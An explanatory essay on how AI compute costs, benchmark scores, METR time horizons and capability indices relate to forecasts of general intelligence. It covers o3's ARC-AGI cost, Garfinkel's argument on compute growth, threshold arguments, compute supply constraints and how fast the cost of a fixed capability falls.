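# Whether Compute Spent per Unit of Capability Predicts Progress Toward General Intelligence

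## What compute per unit of capability means

In December 2024, OpenAI's newest AI system, o3, solved 87.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles of a kind people find easy. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, puts the computing cost at $4,560 a puzzle in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

Forecasters of general intelligence (roughly, an AI system that can do or learn a very wide range of intellectual tasks at about human level) could interpret that result in three ways. It may be a good sign, because the ability now exists and computing tends to get cheaper. It may be a bad sign, because developers who must spend this much on one more gain could be running out of cheaper ways to make progress. Or it may tell them very little, because the cost figure depends on price lists and test settings as much as on what the system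 can do. People who give these answers often have different quantities in mind, and naming the quantities separately resolves some of the disagreement.

### Compute, and what it has to do with money

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

Developers spend training compute once, to produce a model, so its cost is spread over every later use. If training costs $100 million and the model does ten billion tasks, the training cost is one cent per task. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it does a task, so its cost isn't spread across tasks. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's o3 twice on the same 100 puzzles, once with 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle and once with 1,024. Training compute was the same in both runs, but inference compute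 rose by a factor of about 172 and the score rose from 75.7% to 87.5%.

Outsiders rarely see a count of FLOP. They see a count of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and a price per token. Four factors connect the two:

$$\text{cost per task} = \text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{token}} \times \frac{\text{hardware cost}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \text{seller's markup}$$

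Only the first two factors are compute. The other two can change while the computer does the same work, and for o3 the assumed price changed a lot. The expensive run used 5.7 billion tokens, or 57 million per puzzle. ARC Prize first estimated that it cost about $3,400 per puzzle. It then decided that the prices of o1-pro, a much more expensive OpenAI model, were a better guide and raised the estimate to as much as $30,000, as Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. The current figure of $4,560 assumes a third price, $80 per million tokens. The estimates for this one run therefore differ almost ninefold, and OpenAI had not published its own costs at the time of the Sherwood News article.

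Dollars are still the right unit for some purposes, such as forecasting adoption, because buyers pay in dollars. Forecasting whether methods are improving requires a unit closer to FLOP. One way to get closer is to use the prices of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach because many firms sell the same open-weight model, which should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware.

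### How researchers measure capability

Capability is harder to count than compute, and there are three common ways of doing it.

The simplest measure of capability is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system gets right. Scores are easy to understand, but they stop at 100%. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that by July 2026 another model had reached 97.5% on the o3 puzzle set, ARC-AGI-1, which leaves little room to separate strong systems. Equal steps in score are also not equal steps in difficulty, so Gundlach and colleagues convert each score $Y$ to $\ln\left(\frac{Y}{1-Y}\right)$, which stretches the two ends of the scale. On that scale the step from 90% to 95% is nearly twice as large as the step from 50% to 60%, but the formula can't establish whether it is nearly twice as large in any sense that matters for general intelligence.

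A score also depends on the whole set-up, not only on the model. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from the same series, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model at one reasoning setting with two different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). The model scored 62.7% for $26,098 with a plain harness, which let it carry forward only its own written notes. It scored 98.6% for $17,332 with a harness that also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, so a higher score does not always cost more.

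The second measure, the time horizon, expresses capability in human working time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For o3, it was around 110 minutes.

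A time horizon measures how long tasks take human experts, not how long the system works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system with a two-hour horizon may also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

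Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the horizon can differ greatly in other domains. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. It also reports that its error bars have historically been a factor of about two in each direction. The suite has too few long tasks, so METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

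The third measure is an index that combines many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, uses 41 of them. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which is high if a small gain in capability brings a large gain in score. A computer then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known results, under the assumption that

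$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, so the fit can put an old, easy test and a new, hard one on a single scale. This allows comparisons over more years than any one test stays useful. But Epoch AI describes an index value on its own as an abstract number. Its zero point and unit size are conventions, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, mentions that the public index rescales the values to make them easier to read. A model at 150 is therefore not 20% more capable than one at 125.

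If "compute per unit of capability" is read as a literal ratio, the apparent direction of progress can depend on the unit chosen. Suppose one system costs $1 per task, scores 40% on a benchmark and has a time horizon of 10 minutes, while its successor costs $10 per task, scores 80% and has a time horizon of 10 hours. The cost per percentage point has risen fivefold, but the cost per minute of time horizon has fallen by a factor of six.

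### Fixed-capability cost and frontier cost

One way around this is to choose the level of capability by a rule and then look only at the compute needed to reach it. Two rules are common, and people often confuse their results.

Fixed-capability cost is the lowest cost, at a given date, of reaching one unchanging level of performance. Frontier cost is the cost of running the best system available at that date. If system $i$ has score $s_i$ and costs $c_i(t)$ per task at date $t$, then for a chosen level $s$

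$$\text{fixed-capability cost}(t) = \min\{\,c_i(t) : s_i \ge s\,\}$$

$$\text{frontier cost}(t) = c_{*}(t), \quad \text{where } * \text{ is the system with the highest score at } t$$

Both definitions require only that we can tell which of two systems did better on a named test. Neither divides by capability, so the scores don't need to form an equal-interval scale. On a chart with cost on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis, like the one on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, frontier cost is the horizontal position of the highest point. Fixed-capability cost is the horizontal position of the leftmost point at or above the chosen score.

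The word "lowest" matters because models with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in cost. Artificial Analysis reported in *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5, then the leader on a composite index, at about a third of the cost. If those were the only two models on sale, Fable 5 would set the frontier cost, and reaching Sol's level would cost about a third of that. A forecaster who used Fable 5's cost for both levels would overestimate the cost of reaching Sol's level by a factor of about three.

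The table below uses invented numbers for three models that appear over three years. Each entry gives the cost per task of the model, or of a cheaper replacement with the same score.

| | Score | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | $10 | $3 | $1 |
| Model B | 70% | not yet available | $30 | $8 |
| Model C | 90% | not yet available | not yet available | $90 |
| **Fixed-capability cost (50% or better)** | | **$10** | **$3** | **$1** |
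| **Frontier cost** | | **$10** | **$30** | **$90** |

Over the three years, the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls tenfold, while the cost of reaching the frontier rises ninefold. It is therefore arithmetically correct to say either that AI gets ten times cheaper or that it gets nine times more expensive, depending on which cost is measured.

Real prices have moved in both directions too. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a given score became roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper to achieve each year, while the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive to run. They explain that if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much, even though every token is cheaper.

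When a system first reaches a level of capability, its cost is both the latest entry in the series of frontier costs and the first entry in a new series of fixed-capability costs. The $4,560 is therefore another increase in the frontier series and the starting price in the fixed-capability series. A year later, *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* used it as the baseline for what it called "stark" gains in computational efficiency. I suspect that much of the argument between the good-sign and bad-sign camps arises because the same cost belongs to both series.

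The same distinction applies to training. Developers may use more compute to train each new leading model even as the compute needed to match last year's model falls. Epoch AI defines software progress as this fall in required compute. It multiplies training compute by the efficiency gain to get "effective compute". If a new method needs a quarter of the operations for the same result, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP with it is equivalent to $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with the old method. This simple calculation assumes the gain is the same at every scale, which may well be false.

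### Three things one might forecast

What is being forecast also matters. Some people want to know whether present methods can reach general intelligence at all, however much anyone spends. Others want to know when someone will first demonstrate it at any price, or when it will become affordable. Forecasting affordability requires specifying a buyer and a budget, such as an amount below the wage of a person who does the same work.

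How soon an affordable product follows a first demonstration depends on how fast the cost of a fixed level of capability falls. The date of the first demonstration depends more on frontier cost, since somebody has to be able to pay it. The price of a result alone helps least in judging whether present methods suffice, because it doesn't show whether any amount of spending would achieve the next level of capability.

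ARC Prize's post on o3 touched on all of these. It argued that training bigger versions of the 2019–2023 designs would not have been enough and that further progress depended on new ideas. It denied that o3 was already AGI (artificial general intelligence). It also told readers to plan for abilities like o3's to compete with human work on cost "within a fairly short timeline". A person can consistently doubt one family of methods, deny that AGI has arrived, and expect prices to drop quickly.

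The gap between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes affordable matters more for some uses than for others, so a single date for "when AI arrives" would not apply to every use. If a system could do a year's worth of a good laboratory's research for $50 million, a drug company might buy it at once, but the same system would be too expensive for answering customers' letters.

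Definitions of general intelligence also differ, and some include efficiency. In a 2024 post, ARC Prize proposed a test that doesn't mention price: general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Its 2026 article on GPT-6 Astra defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". A system that matched people at everything for $4,560 a task might meet the first standard and fail the second, depending on whether efficiency is measured in dollars, operations or experience. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize counts the actions a player takes. By that measure, Astra did better than the median human on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize still does not claim that it is AGI.

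## What a rising compute bill can and cannot imply

OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2017. Some forecasters concluded that general intelligence was closer than they had thought, while others concluded that it was further away. Both arguments also apply to a single expensive result such as o3's.

### Three readings of one trend

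OpenAI's "AI and Compute" estimates how many operations it took to train well-known systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program. Compute in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months over that period, or grew roughly tenfold each year.

OpenAI argued that the trend should be taken seriously because more compute had led fairly predictably to better performance in many existing domains, and because the growth had room to continue. The hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI concluded that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains made it urgent to work on safety and misuse. That is a claim about preparation, which can be sensible even when the outcome is unlikely.

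Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the trend more boldly before the US Congress that June. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he cited it as a reason why AGI, which he defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, could arrive sooner than people commonly expected. He foresaw at least five more years of substantial increases, an "incoming tsunami of compute", but said nobody knew whether this would be enough without a further breakthrough. He was just as cautious in VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018), where he described researchers as "in a bit of a fog" about whether their simple ideas would keep working. So even the hopeful side claimed only that fast compute growth made early AGI harder to rule out.

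Ben Garfinkel drew the opposite conclusion in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*. People could already see what AI systems could do, so if forecasters had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they must have overestimated how much each increase in compute improved the systems. They must also have overestimated how long the growth could last, since spending that rises so fast soon meets financial and physical limits (Ryan Carey had forecast when). Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, at a level that would disappoint people.

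Garfinkel regarded this as something like the default interpretation, because observers of other research fields usually treat fast-rising inputs as a bad sign. In the drug industry, for example, research spending has grown exponentially while the rate of new discoveries has stayed about the same. He accepted that AI might be different, but wanted to hear why.

A third view is that the size of the bill means very little, because developers with plenty of compute don't bother to save it. On this view, a published cost is only an upper limit on what the result required. DAWNBench, a Stanford contest that began in October 2017, offers some support. The baseline entry for training an image classifier to a set accuracy took ten days and cost $1,112. Less than a year later, a team did it in 30 minutes for $14. Newer chips and discounted rental prices explain part of the saving, but training time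 on the same Google chip also fell from about 12.5 hours to under 3. The entrants relied mostly on techniques that researchers already knew but hadn't bothered to combine.

It is also uncertain whose compute matters. OpenAI's post lists important results that needed very little compute, among them the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. Training the transformer took about 1/250 as much compute as Neural Architecture Search, an automated method for designing networks that is also in OpenAI's data. If such ideas drive progress, the largest compute bills are a poor guide to it. Garfinkel also conceded that the trend covers only the best-funded projects and implies little if the typical researcher's compute is what matters.

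The argument from abundance is weaker at the frontier than for old tasks. Image classification was no longer hard by 2017, and a laboratory can afford to waste compute when the bill is small. DeepMind, by contrast, used an efficient automated search to tune AlphaGo. Compute has also become scarcer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes tight supply and a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips during 2026. Developers who pay those prices have good reason to economise on anything they run every day. They have less reason to economise on a one-off demonstration, where the score attracts the attention. It is hard to explain o3's 1,024 attempts per puzzle in any other way.

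### Garfinkel's argument in numbers

Garfinkel made his case in words, but a simple formula captures it. Let $S$ be a capability score and let $a$ be the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute buys. If $g_C$ is the yearly growth of compute, counted in tenfold steps, then

$$\text{points gained per year} = a \times g_C$$

A tenfold increase each year means $g_C = 1$. A doubling each year means $g_C = \log_{10} 2 \approx 0.30$.

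Suppose capability has been rising by 10 points a year and forecasters believe that compute doubles yearly. They will calculate that each tenfold increase in compute adds $a = 10/0.30 \approx 33$ points. Then they learn that compute has been growing tenfold a year. The score still rose by only 10 points a year, so $a$ is 10, less than a third of their estimate. If the spending boom ends and compute only doubles each year, progress will fall to about 3 points a year, instead of the 10 they would have expected before they learned the true growth rate.

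This calculation takes the 10 points as known. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 essay that replies to Garfinkel, questions that assumption. It treats capability as the product of compute and the quality of algorithms. Someone who discovers that compute was higher than they thought can lower their estimate of the algorithms, as Garfinkel does, or raise their estimate of capability. The second option is open only if they couldn't measure capability well. The essay concedes that Garfinkel's adjustment is probably the right default. When a result has a published score on a fixed test, it is harder to argue that the system is better than it looks, but there is still plenty of room to argue about what the score means for general intelligence.

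If compute grew tenfold a year but half of that growth, measured in tenfold steps, was waste that a careful engineer could have avoided, then useful compute grew by only 0.5 steps a year, and $a$ is 20 rather than 10. A return to doubling would then give 6 points a year instead of 3, provided that developers also stopped adding to the waste. The argument from abundance therefore weakens Garfinkel's conclusion but doesn't reverse it.

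### Adding algorithmic efficiency

So far, compute gets the credit for all progress, including the part that came from more efficient algorithms. Let $g_A$ be the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency, again in tenfold steps. Then

$$\text{points gained per year} = a \times (g_C + g_A)$$

The table repeats the example above for three values of $g_A$. Capability rises by 10 points a year in every row.

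| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | $a$ if compute was doubling | $a$ if compute was growing tenfold | Points per year after compute returns to doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($g_A = 0$) | 33 | 10 | 3.0 |
| About threefold ($g_A = 0.5$) | 12.5 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Tenfold ($g_A = 1$) | 7.7 | 5 | 6.5 |

The outlook for compute is still bad in every row, since $a$ falls. But progress slows less because methods keep improving even when spending stops growing. If efficiency triples each year, progress slows by a little under half, compared with 70% in the original calculation.

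The table assumes that researchers would find better methods just as quickly with less compute. That may be wrong, because they need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this dependence into a model. They let the growth of algorithmic efficiency depend on $E$, the compute that researchers spend on experiments. After a period of adjustment, which they put at months rather than years, the two growth rates settle into a fixed ratio:

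$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute and training compute grow at the same rate, then $g_E = g_C$ and the formula becomes

$$\text{points gained per year} = a \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_C$$

Progress is again proportional to the growth of compute. In the middle row of the table, a return to doubling would also cut the growth of algorithmic efficiency by 70%, and progress would fall to 3 points a year, the same as in the version without algorithms. So progress would be between 3 and 5.3 points a year, depending on how much research on methods needs compute.

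Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so each of their "points" is a doubling of task length. They apply the formula to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A system that completes month-long tasks 50% of the time then arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. These dates are based on the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025. Progress has been faster recently, so the delays are more useful than the dates.

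The evidence behind the model is modest. Whitfill and colleagues checked whether the time horizon rises in a straight line with compute, with both on logarithmic scales, in two families of open-weight models whose members differ in size but share the same methods. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. The line bent slightly downwards at the top, and if that bend is real, the delays would be longer. The model also leaves out researchers' labour. When they included it, halving the growth of compute cut progress by about 45% instead of 50%. A larger omission is the possibility that AI systems speed up research mainly through their own labour, which the model assumes will not happen.

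METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts a milder outcome, in which limits on compute slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and developers partly offset the slowdown by investing more in algorithms.

Recent history suggests that $a$ doesn't stay constant either. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, a tenfold increase corresponded to a gain of about 9 points before reasoning models and 20 points after. Some of the difference may come from compute that the calculation misses, because reasoning models use more of it each time they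 answer and developers have published few training figures since early 2025. Even so, a forecaster in early 2024 who had measured $a$ accurately and assumed that it would last would have expected less than half the progress that followed.

### When a threshold changes the answer

Garfinkel grants one exception, which applies if general intelligence needs some minimum amount of compute and a forecaster can estimate that amount without looking at how quickly AI has been improving. Forecasters usually do this by estimating the computing power of the human brain. Fast growth in compute is then a reason to expect general intelligence sooner, since developers will reach the minimum sooner.

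The effect can be large. If the threshold is a thousand times today's compute, we reach it in ten years if compute doubles every year and in three if it grows tenfold every year. The calculation doesn't use the returns on compute so far, so the fall in $a$ doesn't affect it.

Garfinkel lists three premises that the argument needs. The forecaster must have a credible estimate of the compute threshold that doesn't rest on recent progress. Compute must reach that threshold before its growth runs into limits. Having that much compute must also be nearly sufficient for developers to quickly train systems to do a large share of what people do. He thought it very difficult to make all three convincing at once.

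The second premise bears on his point about sustainability. If compute grows tenfold a year for two years and then goes back to doubling annually, the thousandfold threshold is more than five years away. If the threshold is a million times today's level, the same two-year burst shortens a wait of about twenty years by less than five.

*On AI and Compute* relies on the threshold argument and shows how much that argument depends on its third premise. The essay predicts that compute will pass several brain-based milestones within a few years, but that the world will then be "left waiting on algorithmic advances" before anyone has a human-level system. If the algorithms are still missing, compute wasn't nearly sufficient, and reaching the threshold early brings general intelligence forward only to the extent that extra compute helps people find those algorithms.

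In the discussion below the essay, a commenter asked its author whether Garfinkel would be right if some measure of capability marked human level more convincingly than the brain's compute does. The author said yes, provided people had already known where AI stood on that measure and how fast it was advancing. So the two sides disagree more about what a forecast should rest on than about what the compute data imply. Learning how much compute past progress took should lead someone who extrapolates from visible progress to forecast a later date, and someone who counts operations up to a fixed target to forecast an earlier one.

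### Whether compute can keep growing

Compute is growing more slowly than it was in 2018, but still very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Epoch also estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, which together give roughly fivefold growth.

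The leading laboratories have increased their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share kept growing at that pace from 20%, it would reach about 80% within five years. From then on, they could grow only as fast as total supply. To keep quadrupling their compute, they would need the world's yearly AI investment to more than double from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

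Spending had not slowed by the autumn of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. But this spending is getting harder to fund. The combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

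Companies' spending plans for the next few years differ. Alphabet, Google's parent, expects to spend significantly more in 2027, as The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports. Its shares fell by more than 10% in the hours after it announced its results. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then decline, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

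Supply also limits how quickly companies can add compute. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered computing capacity late, and shortages of advanced chips and of power for data centres have persisted. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading AI company will draw around 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, or 0.8% of US generating capacity. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

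Larger projects take longer to build, too. Epoch AI estimates that renting $30 million of chips takes almost no time, while building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. A $300 billion investment would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute therefore adds about a year, which would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect may be smaller. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The estimate also assumed that OpenAI's compute spending would grow 2.2-fold a year, but Brockman has since testified that it would triple in 2026.

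Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, but this source of growth may run out. Runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. On the current trend, frontier models will reach that limit around 2027, though developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

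Progress would slow but continue if training budgets stopped growing. Better chips would still raise compute about 1.5-fold a year, which is a quarter of the present growth rate measured in orders of magnitude. Under the formula above, progress would also fall to a quarter of its present rate if better methods depend entirely on compute. If algorithmic efficiency kept rising threefold a year regardless of compute, progress would continue at a little over half its present rate.

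### What to find out before moving a forecast

A large compute bill gives a forecaster new information only if they expected a smaller one. In 2018, the capabilities were already public and the compute was the surprise, so Garfinkel's argument pushed forecasts later. With o3, the score and the bill became public at the same time, so a forecaster has to compare how many points the extra compute added with how many earlier increases added on the same test.

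Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute has so far raised scores by 10 points, and a new system scores 20 points more than the last one. If it used a hundred times the compute, it fits the old trend exactly. The extra spending only brought forward an expected result, so the forecast for general intelligence should hardly move. If it used only ten times the compute, returns have doubled and the forecast should move earlier. If it used a thousand times the compute, returns have fallen by a third. Training compute and inference compute have to be compared separately, because their returns may be quite different.

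The forecaster also needs to know whether the developer was trying to save compute. If it wasn't, it used more compute than the result required, and a low return may reflect carelessness rather than difficulty. The forecaster also needs to know how much of the gain came from a new method, and whether the search for such methods would continue if compute became scarce. A forecast that depends on a threshold needs an estimate of that threshold that is independent of recent progress, and some reason to think that compute is nearly all that is missing.

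Finally, developers have to be able to afford the next increase in compute. If the next gain needs another hundredfold rise in training compute, they will reach that level in about three years at the present growth rate of fivefold a year, or in more than eleven years if budgets stop growing and only the chips improve.

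## Measuring how fast an ability gets cheaper

How soon most buyers can afford an expensive new ability depends on how fast its fixed-capability cost falls. Published estimates of the decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers measured, so forecasters need to know how an estimate was produced before using it.

### Following the cheapest model

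Researchers usually choose a test and a target score. For each date, they find the cheapest system that reaches that score and work out what it costs to run. Then they fit a trend to those costs.

Ben Cottier and colleagues did this for six benchmarks in a 2025 Epoch AI study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. One of their series uses GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions with four answer choices each, as its threshold. GPT-4 got 33% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The table lists each model that reached at least that score at a lower price than every earlier model that had done so.

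| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months. Someone who compares only the first and last rows will get a fall of about 26-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues instead fit a line through all six points:

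$$\ln c(t) = a - g\,t, \qquad r = e^{g}$$

Here $c(t)$ is the lowest price at time $t$ (in years), $g$ is the yearly fall in its logarithm and $r$ is the factor by which the price falls each year. Their fit gives $r = 40$. The fitted line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's, so it is steeper than a line joining those two prices. With only six prices, the choice between the two methods changes the answer by half.

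Studies report this rate in different units. If the price falls 47% a quarter, 53% of it remains after each quarter, and $0.53^4 \approx 0.08$, so the price falls about 13-fold a year. If the price falls at a log rate of $g = 0.51$ a year, $e^{-0.51} \approx 60\%$ of it remains after a year, a fall of 40%, or 1.7-fold.

Cottier and colleagues repeated the exercise for each record score on the six benchmarks. The yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest trends began after January 2024, and the median rose to 200-fold when they dropped all earlier data. They kept only series with at least four points, which probably favours fast falls because it excludes levels of performance that few cheaper models matched.

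Price per token is a good enough guide if the models use about the same number of tokens. Reasoning models use many more, so Cottier and colleagues left them out. Price per token can also understate how fast an ability gets cheaper. Jean-Stanislas Denain gives an example in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting used about 5 million to get the same score.

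That is nearly nine times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold, so GPT-5.2 must have cost nearly three times as much per token. Anyone who looked only at token prices would have missed the fall in the cost of the result. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall in a year.

### Why the same result gets cheaper

Developers and sellers can reduce all four factors in the cost of a task.

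Developers reduce the number of tokens by training models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. They reduce the operations per token by getting the same ability out of a smaller model, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Once a leading model can write out good reasoning, the developer has plenty of data for training smaller models. Developers also reduce the operations per token with the "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each token.

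Better serving software also helps. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is quicker than producing them one by one. Other techniques compress a model's working memory of the text so far.

Newer chips usually cost less per operation, though tight supply has recently pushed chip prices up. Competition between AI labs reduces their markup. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks in 2026.

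Sellers can remove a markup only once, so if four-fifths of a price is markup, competition can make the product at most five times cheaper. The technical causes of falling prices may also run out. Denain expects that models below some size can't have strong general abilities, however well developers distil them. He also notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. The price of a given ability may therefore have fallen less in real work than on benchmarks.

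Denain was replying to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that recent AI progress depends on longer outputs and so imposes a lasting cost on users. Denain accepts that the cost can be significant at first but disputes that it lasts. Ord's hourly cost figures all come from models that led the field when they were released, so they don't show how cheap the same abilities became later. Denain estimates that the cost of a given ability then falls "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year.

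### Pricing whole test runs

The best support for Denain's range comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who calculated the price of a complete run of each benchmark. They multiplied token counts from Epoch AI by the lowest prices on archived pages of Artificial Analysis from April 2024 to November 2025. They recorded a new data point whenever a seller changed a model's price. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models.

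Instead of following one score at a time, they fit all scores together:

$$\ln(\text{price}_{it}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\left(\frac{Y_i}{1-Y_i}\right) + \beta_2\, t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_i$ is model $i$'s score, $\beta_1$ measures how much more a better score costs, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what the other terms don't explain. The yearly fall in cost at a constant score is $e^{-\beta_2}$. The main results include only efficient models, meaning those for which no earlier model had both a better score and a lower cost.

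The table gives their results for GPQA Diamond, for practice papers in the style of the AIME (a US school mathematics contest), and for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software. Each number is the factor by which the price falls in a year.

| Test | Efficient models | 90% interval | All models | Efficient open-weight models, after removing cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
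| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| AIME practice papers | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 | too few models |

"5 to 10 times a year" is a fair summary of the results for the two question-and-answer tests. It is much less certain for software, where the researchers had 13 data points from efficient models. The interval for SWE-bench Verified extends below a factor of 1, which would mean a price rise, so the price may not have fallen at all.

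Gundlach and colleagues use the last column to estimate that better algorithms make a given score about three times cheaper each year. Efficient open-weight models, which carry little markup, became about 4.6 times cheaper a year on both question-and-answer tests. The researchers divided that figure by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper chips. "Algorithms" here covers everything else that lowers technical cost, including better training data and distillation.

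The estimate depends heavily on which models it includes. Across all open-weight models, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.9 for the AIME papers and a factor of 0.85, which would mean no progress, for GPQA Diamond. Including only efficient models makes sense for estimating how cheaply a buyer can get a result, since only those models matter for that question. The threefold figure is less certain as a measure of how fast the field's methods improve.

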